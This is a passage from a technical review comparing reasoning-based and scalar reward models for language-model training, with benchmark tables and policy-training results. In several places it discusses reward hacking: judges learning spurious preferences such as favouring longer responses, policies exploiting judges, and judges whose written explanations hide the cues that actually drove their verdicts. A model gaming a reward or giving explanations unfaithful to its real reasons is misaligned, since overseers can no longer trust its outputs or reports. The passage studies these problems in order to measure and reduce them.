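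RM-R1's best version, which has 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB (a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness). The best scalar model in the comparison has 70 billion parameters and averaged 78.8. RM-R1's lead comes mainly from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 against 70.9, and especially from that benchmark's mathematics questions. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, with 95.1 against 90.9.

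RRM did best at picking correct answers. The 32B version picked a correct response from 32 candidates for 89.8% of the problems in PPE's mathematics set, compared with 56.3% for a 27B Skywork scalar model.

To measure how much of such gains comes from reasoning, researchers need to compare against a direct judge trained on the same data. Chen, Li and colleagues trained one from the 32B Qwen model. It averaged 77.4 on the three benchmarks, and the RM-R1 version of the same model averaged 81.2. Most of the difference was on RMB, while on RewardBench the two were half a point apart. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the direct judge was trained with ordinary fine-tuning and RM-R1 with reinforcement learning.

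These judges have done less well on newer benchmarks. RRM's 32B version scored 91.2 on the original RewardBench, within about three points of the leading scalar model in the RRM paper's comparison. On RewardBench 2, it trails an 8B scalar model by 14 points.

The strongest successors change either the resources the judge can use or what it learns from. *Skill-RM* gives the judge checking tools, and RationaleRM rewards it for its written reasons.

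### More samples and longer reasoning

A scalar model always gives the same response the same score, so running it again adds no information. A judge can write a different judgment each time, and developers can combine the results. RRM and the main version of J1 use a majority vote, while DeepSeek-GRM adds up its scores. If three judgments give response A scores of 7, 8 and 7 and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6, A wins by 22 to 20, even though the first judgment was a tie.

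| Judge | Benchmark | One judgment | Several judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | average of four scores | 67.9 | 71.0 (32 judgments) |
| RRM, 7B | RewardBench | 82.2 | 84.8 (16) |
| RRM, 32B | RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.9 (16) |
| J1, 70B, comparing pairs | PPE | 69.6 | 70.4 (32) |
| J1, 70B, scoring singly | PPE | 57.9 | 70.0 (32) |

The 12-point gain in the last row stands out. This version of J1 often gave both responses the same score, which counted as a failure, and averages of 32 scores seldom tie. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from finer scores, and a developer might get part of it with less computation by weighting the possible grades by their probabilities, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did in training. For judges that compare pairs, 16 or 32 times the computation raised scores by between one and three points.

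DeepSeek-GRM made most of its gain with the first eight judgments, which brought it to 70.6. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a second reward model to predict whether each judgment was correct. Counting only the half it rated highest raised the average to 72.0 with eight judgments and 72.8 with 32.

Extra computation can also add little because the task is nearly solved. RRM's 32B version picked a correct answer from eight candidates per MATH problem 90.0% of the time using a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons. Comparing every pair eight times takes 224 judgments and raised the figure to 90.5%.

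The other way to use more compute is to reason for longer. Chen, Li and colleagues trained and tested a 14B judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgment, and its average score on three benchmarks rose with the limit. RRM's accuracy on RewardBench also rose with longer limits at all three model sizes.

DeepSeek's researchers reached a less favourable conclusion. On 300 RewardBench pairs, DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens than DeepSeek-GRM but scored 84.9, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0 on the full set. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on reasoning questions (95.6 to 83.8) but much worse on safety (73.3 to 88.0). However, Whitehouse and colleagues measured 90.6 overall for DeepSeek-R1 and 86.4 on safety, so the weak safety result may be due more to the prompt or the small sample than to long reasoning. Reinforcement learning lengthened DeepSeek-GRM's judgments most on reasoning questions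 and hardly at all on chat, and it slightly shortened them on safety.

### Where reasoning helps little

*Reward Reasoning Model* includes the most useful comparison by subject, because its direct judges had the same starting models and training data as RRM. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench:

| Category | Direct, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Direct, 32B | Reasoning, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
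| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |

Reasoning before judging raised scores on reasoning questions by 7 to 11 points. In the other categories, the effect was small or went in opposite directions for the 7B and 32B models. The largest losses were on safety for the 7B model and on Chat Hard for the 32B model. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so a four-point loss is about 18 pairs, which suggests a real decline but doesn't prove one.

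Training also helps less with predicting human preferences than with judging checkable answers. It raised J1's 70B version from 65.7 to 72.9 on PPE's checkable questions, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 on PPE's human votes. A judge can work out the answer to a checkable question and compare the replies with it, but there may be nothing to work out when people disagree about which of two pleasant replies they like better. Similarly, in RM-R1's ablations, reinforcement learning alone raised the 32B model's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 86.3 to 94.4, but lowered its score on ordinary chat from 95.8 to 92.5. Distillation recovered most of that loss.

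Reasoning judges do not always beat scalar models on checkable questions, though. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same 27B base model and compatible data. The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM on PPE's checkable questions by 66.7 to 59.8 and on the human votes by 68.3 to 64.7, but lost on RewardBench and RMB. With 32 judgments and the second reward model, DeepSeek-GRM still reached only 63.2 on the checkable questions. When the researchers showed it the correct answers, it scored 91.6. It could compare a response with a known answer but often could not find the answer itself, so a judge's ability to solve such questions probably limits how accurately it can judge the responses.

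### Tests in policy training

Of the four 2025 papers, only *Reward Reasoning Model* reports training a policy with its judge. The DeepSeek researchers left this to future work and noted that generative reward models are much slower than scalar ones of the same size, which hinders their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. RM-R1 and J1 report only benchmark results. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of reasoning judges in policy training was still lacking, and gave this as the reason for their own study.

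RRM's first test used GRPO on questions without reference answers. The policy, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote eight responses to each question. RRM's 32B version compared each response with four others chosen at random and picked the better one each time. The Elo system, used in chess, converted these wins and losses into a rating for each response, which served as its reward. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning with known answers, rose steadily during training. A judge can thus improve a policy's accuracy without reference answers, at least on questions of this kind.

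In the second test, three judges each labelled the same 80,000 pairs of responses, and a Qwen2.5 7B model was trained with DPO on each set of labels. The untrained model scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions. The trained models scored 51.9 with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with those of RRM's 7B version and 55.4 with those of the 32B version. The margins of error for the GPT-4o and 32B results overlap. Because the pairs were fixed in advance, the policy could not search for responses that fool the judge.

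Neither test included the direct judges from the benchmark comparison or any scalar model. The results therefore show that RRM works as a reward model, but not whether its reasoning made the policies better.

### What the reward leaves unchecked

The reward in all these systems depends on the verdict or score, not on the reasoning behind it. GRPO then gives every token of a judgment the same advantage, so when the verdict is right, false statements in the reasoning are reinforced as much as sound ones. With only two possible verdicts, a judge whose reasoning is irrelevant to the question is still right half the time. Over many pairs, the effects of these chance successes and failures should roughly cancel out, but bad reasoning that correlates with the labels keeps being reinforced. If longer responses usually win in the training data, for example, a judge can learn to prefer them and then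 justify the choice with a plausible explanation.

An example that Chen, Li and colleagues chose to show RM-R1's strengths also shows this weakness. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven without explanation, and response B explains seven. A judge trained without distillation weighed relevance, coverage and clarity, and wrongly chose A. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, and correctly chose B. But its written reasoning included the claim that vision loss, one of the symptoms in A, is not typical of the disease. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and standard medical descriptions list vision problems as a symptom. In training, this judgment would earn the full reward of 1 despite this mistake.

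## Checking that a judge's reasons support its verdicts

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that had almost the same benchmark scores but led to very different policies when used in training. One was the 32B version of RRM, whose developers rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The other was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model with no extra training as a judge.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
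|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

HelpSteer3 is a set of human preferences with the annotators' written reasons. Lai and colleagues split each RewardBench 2 prompt's four responses into three pairs. This makes guessing easier, so the resulting scores are not comparable with standard RewardBench 2 scores.

They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with each judge, using PPO. Another model had written a reference response to every prompt. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its response to the reference, and −1 if the judge did not or if the response was too long. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM.

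A developer who looked only at the three benchmark scores would have had no warning. The two judges differed much more in the reasons they wrote than in those scores.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A sympathises and gives advice in a bulleted list. Response B explains the physiology of stage fright and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks A, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan. If the judge did pick A for its bullet points, a policy trained with this judge would learn to use more of them, whether or not they help.

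Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. They measure it by comparing the judge's reasons with reference reasons for the same pair:

- spurious correctness = right verdicts with mismatched reasons / all right verdicts
- fidelity score = right verdicts with matching reasons / all pairs

The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

Suppose two judges each compare ten pairs and get eight right, an accuracy of 80%. The first judge's reasons match the reference in seven of the eight, so its spurious correctness is 1/8, or 12.5%, and its fidelity score is 7/10, or 70%. The second judge's reasons match in only three, so its spurious correctness is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its fidelity score is 3/10, or 30%.

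On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, giving them fidelity scores of 30.6 and 44.5. The gap was similar on RewardBench 2 (36.7% versus 20.1%) and wider on PPE's human votes (62.4% versus 36.9%).

### How a second model compares the reasons

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have labels but no comments, so Gemini received the correct label and wrote a justification for it.

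Gemini 3 Pro also did the checking. It picked out the decisive points in the reference, looked for them in the judge's text, and recorded a match or a mismatch. If the reference identifies a calculation error and the judge's text criticizes tone, the reasons don't match. Vague remarks, such as that one response is more detailed, don't count as matches either.

A second model checks a judge's reasons much more accurately when it has a human's reasons to compare them with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 49 judgments by hand in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and tested ways of telling sound critiques from flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 92% when it compared the critique's core points with a human's. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

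People can prefer the same response for different good reasons, so the method wrongly counts a judge as spuriously correct when it gives a sound reason missing from the reference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the decisive reasons must usually be fairly objective because strong models seldom mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro's mismatch rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 is poor evidence for that, since Gemini wrote the reference reasons and also graded the matches. The rates for GPT-5 (11.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.5%), both with reasoning, are better evidence. People checked Gemini's matching on only 53 judgments, all from Qwen3-14B, and agreement was good, with an F1 of 0.90 (1 is perfect).

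Most models mismatched less often when they reasoned first, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 24.9% without reasoning to 29.5% with it. Among purpose-built judges, those trained on example judgments had lower rates. The 32B version of RM-R1 that first learned from explanations by Claude and o3 had a rate of 32.9%, while the version that skipped this stage had 50.7%. RRM, which also had no examples to imitate, had the highest rate of these judges. The judges started from different models, so the examples may not fully explain the differences. gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, had a rate of 37.9%.

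### Rewarding the verdict alone, or the reasons too

Lai and colleagues next trained judges of their own from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The outcome-trained judges earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The reason-trained judges earned 1 only if the verdict was correct and a checker also accepted the reasons. Using Gemini as the checker would have cost too much at this scale, so gpt-oss-120b did the job. On HelpSteer3, the judges scored as follows:

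| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-trained | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reason-trained | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-trained | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, reason-trained | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Outcome training raised the 14B judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Out of 100 pairs, right verdicts with matching reasons fell from about 44 to 40, while those with mismatched reasons rose from about 30 to 35. A benchmark that counts only verdicts would show an improvement. The 8B judge barely changed, so outcome training does not always have this effect.

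Lai and colleagues then used each of the six judges to train a Qwen3-8B policy and averaged each policy's results over eight tests. Programs can score five of the tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions. Language models grade the other three: WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge.

| Judge used in training | All eight tests | Five scored by programs | Three graded by language models |
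|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-trained | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reason-trained | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-trained | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, reason-trained | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Policies trained with the reason-trained judges had the highest average scores at both sizes, about two points above those trained with the outcome-trained judges. Outcome training gained almost nothing over leaving the judge untrained, and at 8B the policy's average was half a point lower than with the untrained judge.

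The result looks less impressive given the last two columns. No policy beat the starting point on the program-scored tests, so all of the net gain comes from tests graded by language models. Those graders may favor the same qualities as Gemini, whose reasons shaped the reason-trained judges. Still, reason training led to smaller losses on the program-scored tests than outcome training did, most clearly in the 8B runs.

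The reason-trained judges also had more information to learn from, because each training pair came with an explanation from a much stronger model. A judge fine-tuned directly on those explanations might have done just as well, but Lai and colleagues did not train one.

### Fidelity as a predictor

Across their judges, Lai and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy correlated only weakly with the average score of the policy trained with it, at 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE's human votes. Fidelity correlated strongly, at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. If these correlations held in general, developers could choose judges by fidelity rather than accuracy.

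But there were only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM, and four of them were Lai and colleagues' own. RRM has a large effect on the result because its accuracy was ordinary but training with it ruined the policy. Without RRM, the correlations for accuracy rise to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65, and those for fidelity fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on each benchmark, but six judges are too few to establish a difference of this size. A measured correlation of 0.81 from six points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

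Fidelity also fails to predict how outcome training affected the policies. At 14B, outcome training lowered fidelity on all three benchmarks, yet the policy's average rose slightly. At 8B, it raised fidelity on two of the three, and the policy's average fell. Both changes in the policy averages were half a point or less and may be noise. Fidelity did distinguish the reason-trained judges at one end from RRM at the other.

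RRM's failure could also have other causes, such as its lineage. Malik and colleagues found that training worked poorly when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the Qwen3-8B policy, while RRM comes from an older Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But lineage can't explain the differences among the six Qwen3 judges.

Other attempts to find a better measure than accuracy have also had mixed results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting a reward model's ranking errors by how much harm they do in training. The weighted measure usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with policy quality could still be weak.

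### Matching reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in the same month in the RationaleRM paper, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using reasons from human annotators. They used GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate reasons, and kept examples with three to seven reasons. The judge lists its own reasons, and a language model pairs them with the human ones, scoring each pair from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used only once, so a judge can't get credit for several specific reasons with one general remark. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all examples.

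In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the better response. Annotators had given four reasons for preferring it, including that the worse response exceeded the limit and never named the app. The reasons from o3 matched three of the four. Those from o3-mini matched none. It based its choice on the better response's emoji and "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking the length. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

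This measure gives partial credit, and so does the training reward built on it:

reward = verdict × (sum of the precision at each matched reason) / (number of human reasons)

The verdict counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Precision at each position is the share of the judge's reasons, from the top of its list to that position, that match a human reason. Suppose there are four human reasons, the verdict is correct, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The precisions at those matches are 1/1 and 2/3, so the reward is 1.67/4 = 0.42. If the matches were fourth and fifth instead, the reward would be (0.25 + 0.40)/4 = 0.16. The reward is therefore higher when the judge puts important reasons first.

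Outcome training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On a separate set of creative writing, outcome training lowered it from 0.24 to 0.17, and the combined reward raised it only to 0.25. The share of the outcome-trained judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other also rose, from 18% to 62%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained policies for 90 steps with GRPO and tested them on Arena-Hard v2. On hard prompts, the policy trained with the outcome-trained judge scored 19.1 and the policy trained with the reason-trained judge scored 21.2, but the margins of error overlap. On creative writing, the scores were 62.0 and 69.1, a clear difference. A language model graded these tests as well.

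A third team found an advantage of similar size. Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a 7B judge for critiques that resembled human ones, then trained a policy with it. Against a policy trained with an outcome-trained judge, that policy won 52% of comparisons, lost 39% and tied the rest. These figures are averages over four language-model graders, whose margins ranged from about 5 to 23 points.

A later comparison was less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges from a 12B Gemma model with several of these methods and used each to train a 4B policy:

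| Judge's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Method of Wang, Wang and colleagues | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Neither earlier method did noticeably better than outcome training here. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues was at a disadvantage because it needs reasons given by people, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. To use the other pairs as well, EnGRICH trains a second model on those 12,000 to list the points a good critique should cover, then uses that model's lists for the rest.

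The IFEval result matters most because programs check whether responses follow the instructions, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's taste. EnGRICH's lead over outcome training on IFEval is 18 of 541 prompts. That is encouraging but within the range of chance, and EnGRICH's own developers ran the test.

### Whether the reasons drive the verdict

None of these measures shows why the judge chose its verdict. A judge that favours longer responses could still write reasons that match the human ones. A judge can also give verdicts that do not follow from its reasons, as Wang, Liu and colleagues' judge began to do when they rewarded only the reasons.

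Researchers test what drives a verdict by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer with the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the dates 57% of the time. But the models had to give their choice before their reason, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

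A reasoning judge writes its reasons before its verdict, but it may have settled on the verdict before it starts writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool. The researchers could often read the decision from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

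Other evidence suggests that the text does contribute. In a similar test on one reasoning model, reported in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could partly read the answer in advance but had little success in changing it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges generally became less consistent when told to skip the explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it.

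For training, the verdict matters more than the explanation, because the policy in these experiments received only a reward based on the verdict. Better reasons can help the policy only if they come with better verdicts on its responses. A low fidelity score is therefore a good reason to suspect a judge, but a high score doesn't rule out hidden preferences.

A developer can try to tie a judge's verdicts more closely to its reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source text, before giving any preference. The judges could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them alone. In tests on 1,000 summaries, this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels.

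## Choosing between a scalar reward model and a generative one

A developer who doubts a generative judge's reasons could use a scalar reward model instead, which costs less to run and scores highest on several benchmarks. The choice should depend on which kind trains the better policy. A fair test would use the same policy and prompts for both reward models, build them from the same language model and preference data, and give them equal computation. The best experiments so far come close to meeting all these conditions except equal computation, because a judge that writes out its reasoning uses more than a scalar model of the same size.

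### Same starting model, same labels

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most closely matched comparison in *RRC*. They trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same Llama models, at 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same 40,500 human preferences. They also trained the judge, but not the scalar model, on the annotators' written comments. Each reward model then scored the rollouts of the same 8B Llama policy in GRPO.

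GRPO needs a number for each rollout, while this judge compares two responses. One common solution is to compare each rollout with a reference response from the same policy, and to use the probability of the token that names the rollout as the winner. The researchers also tried comparing the rollouts with each other and counting each one's wins. With the 8B reward models, the policies scored as follows:

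| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Judge, probability of verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Judge, number of wins | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 55.1 |

Language models grade the first two tests, and the other two have known answers. When the judge's probabilities were used as rewards, the policy trained with the judge beat the one trained with the scalar model on AlpacaEval 2 and lost on the other three tests. A judge that has written out its reasoning for a verdict tends to give that verdict nearly all the probability, so a slight preference produces almost the same reward as a strong one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a recent language model, describes the same problem. Counting how many others in its group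 each rollout beats avoids the problem, because in a group of eight that number can range from zero to seven.

The policy trained with the judge, using wins as rewards, scored higher than the policy trained with the scalar model on all four tests, including the two that don't depend on a grader's preferences. The main comparison has no run that also converts the scalar model's scores into ranks, so some of the lead may come from ranking rather than from the judge.

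*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained all its reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 6,000 preference pairs. The scalar model and the judges that wrote short explanations were equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at about 72%, but the policies trained with them differed more. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the grader, rose from 24.5% before training to 27.5% with the scalar model and almost 32% with these judges. Again, the judges compared rollouts while the scalar model scored each one separately. The judges also took a majority of four votes.

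Judges that reasoned longer scored much higher on RM-Bench (75.1 against 67.8 for a short-reasoning judge), but the policies trained with them did no better on the length-corrected measure. One of these policies reached 47.2% without the correction, and its answers were nearly a quarter longer than those of the policy trained with the scalar model.

### LatentRM

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. Its model, LatentRM, has two parts, both made from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first, the generator, reads a prompt with all the candidate responses, writes criteria, assesses each response and gives it a score from 0 to 10. The second part reads this text and outputs its own number at the point just before each written score. The reward is this number rather than the written score.

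Both parts learn from the same quantity. If x is the prompt with its responses, z the generator's text and y the labelled ranking, training maximises the average over z of

log p(y | x, z)

where the second part supplies the probability. It learns as an ordinary scalar model does, by raising the probability of the labelled ranking. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, with this log probability as its reward. Suppose it writes two analyses of a pair, and the second part gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 after reading one and 0.6 after reading the other. The rewards are −0.11 and −0.51, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of 0.20 and −0.20. A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts might have got both right and learned nothing from the pair.

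Lee and colleagues trained three reward models from the same starting model on the same 43,201 examples: a scalar model, a judge, and a hybrid whose generator's reward came from its own written scores. They then used each one to train a Qwen3-4B-Instruct policy for 100 GRPO steps. They compared the policies on 200 prompts from each of five datasets, using Qwen3.7-plus as the evaluator and correcting for length.

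| Opponent of LatentRM's policy | LatentRM's win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the judge | 51.5% |
| Policy trained with the hybrid | 52.0% |

LatentRM's policy had a win rate 1.6 points higher against the scalar-trained policy than against the base model. Lee and colleagues infer that training with the scalar model made the policy worse through overoptimisation. This evidence is indirect, and the difference is no larger than the sampling error of each win rate. The table does support the weaker conclusion that training with the judge visibly improved the policy, while training with the scalar model did not.

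The 51.5% result is compatible with a tie, so it doesn't show that LatentRM trains better policies than an ordinary judge. Each method was also run only once, and the generative models could use up to 8,192 tokens per judgment.

### RLLM

The biggest gains come from a much less even comparison. In *RLLM* (short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model), Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues used the J1 method to train a judge on responses from the same policy it would later score. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of hard math and science problems, and gpt-oss-120b used reference answers to mark them right or wrong. The judge, Qwen3-32B, was then trained on 18,774 of these responses to reason about each one and predict its mark without seeing the reference answer.

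The policy trained on 3,000 math problems whose answers, such as formulas, can't be reliably checked by a program. It was tested on five math contests with numerical answers.

| Reward model | Type | Contest average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | scalar | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 36.0 |
| AceMath-RM, 7B | scalar, for math | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | prompted judge | 35.7 |
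| Qwen3, 1.7B | prompted judge | 38.8 |
| Qwen3, 32B | prompted judge | 41.9 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | prompted judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3, 32B | trained judge | 43.4 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, the leading model on RewardBench 2 in 2025, hardly improved the policy. Training the 32B judge raised its accuracy on the policy's responses from 70% to 81%, but the policy trained with it scored only 1.5 points higher than the one trained with the prompted version. Nearly all of that difference came from one contest. On the other four, the policy averaged 45.9 with the trained judge and 45.7 with the prompted one.

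Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues also trained policies with Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers with reference answers by fixed rules. On problems with easily checked answers, the Math-Verify policy averaged 39.6, and the policy trained with a judge that saw the reference answers averaged 40.9. On problems with hard-to-check answers, they averaged 35.7 and 43.2. A judge is therefore most useful where the program fails. The policy trained with a judge that did not see the reference answers did as well on the hard-to-check problems, averaging 43.4 (see the table).

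For ordinary chat prompts, Qwen3-1.7B acted as its own judge. It read two rollouts at a time, scored each from 0 to 10, and then read them in the opposite order. A rollout's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. The researchers also tried scoring rollouts one at a time, judging three at once, and comparing every rollout with one chosen at random, as in *Writing-Zero* (Lu, 2025). GPT-4o graded AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard v2.

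| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Self-judge, one at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Self-judge, all pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Self-judge, three at a time | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

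The policy trained with the judge lost to the one trained with Skywork on two of the three tests when the judge scored rollouts one at a time. It beat Skywork's policy on all three when the judge instead compared every pair of rollouts, though Athene's policy was still slightly better on creative writing. With eight rollouts, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgments, while scoring each rollout once takes eight.

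### Text, size and pretraining

The 32B judges in RLLM have four times as many parameters as the scalar models, so their lead doesn't isolate what writing contributes. The Skywork model and the Llama judge in the contest table are both built from Llama 3.1 8B, and their policies scored 36.0 and 35.7. The Llama judge had no training as a judge, and its ability to write gave it no advantage over a well-trained scalar model. The Qwen3-1.7B judge is far smaller, yet its policy scored about three points higher than either. Unlike the other two, it had already been trained by its developers to reason about problems like these. Going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters added another three points.

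Model family could also explain some of this, as it may have in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues. The Qwen3 judges came from the same family as the policy, while the Llama-based reward models did not. But when Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues switched to a Llama-based policy, which should have favoured Skywork, the Qwen3-1.7B judge still came out ahead, 15.1 to 13.5. No run included the most direct control, a scalar model built on Qwen3.

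A large generative judge can also produce a worse policy than smaller scalar models do. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes DPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that drew prompts from the same source but used different reward models. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rated each response from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples. On InFoBench, a test of instructions with many requirements, the policy trained with these ratings scored 76.1, below the 78.1 the model scored before DPO. Policies trained with scalar models of 27 and 8 billion parameters scored 82.0 and 83.5. A policy trained with the same judge scored 84.1 when the judge rated responses against a checklist written for each instruction and programs checked some of the items. On IFEval, only training with the checklist improved the model.

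Increasing size seems to help judges more than scalar models. In benchmark tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, scalar models scored higher than judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little at 70 billion, while judges improved a great deal between 7 and 32 billion.

### The case for scalar models

Scalar models are faster, which matters when every training step needs hundreds of scores. They also make finer distinctions between responses. Beam's developers found that when their judge scored responses one at a time, the scores for a prompt fell within about a quarter of the available range. On new examples from the datasets used in training, Lee and colleagues' scalar model reproduced the labelled rankings better than their judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.59.

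Good scalar models remain strong on benchmarks too. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), an 8B Skywork model averaged 76.9 across five benchmarks, while three older judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged between 65.6 and 68.5. The paper also shows that a reward model can express uncertainty without generating text. Its model uses a small added network to draw 32 scores for each response. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, excluding the 30% on which the model was least certain raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

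Scalar models can also do better in training. In the checklist experiments, the policy trained with the 27B Skywork model scored much higher than the checklist policy on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

### The case for generative models

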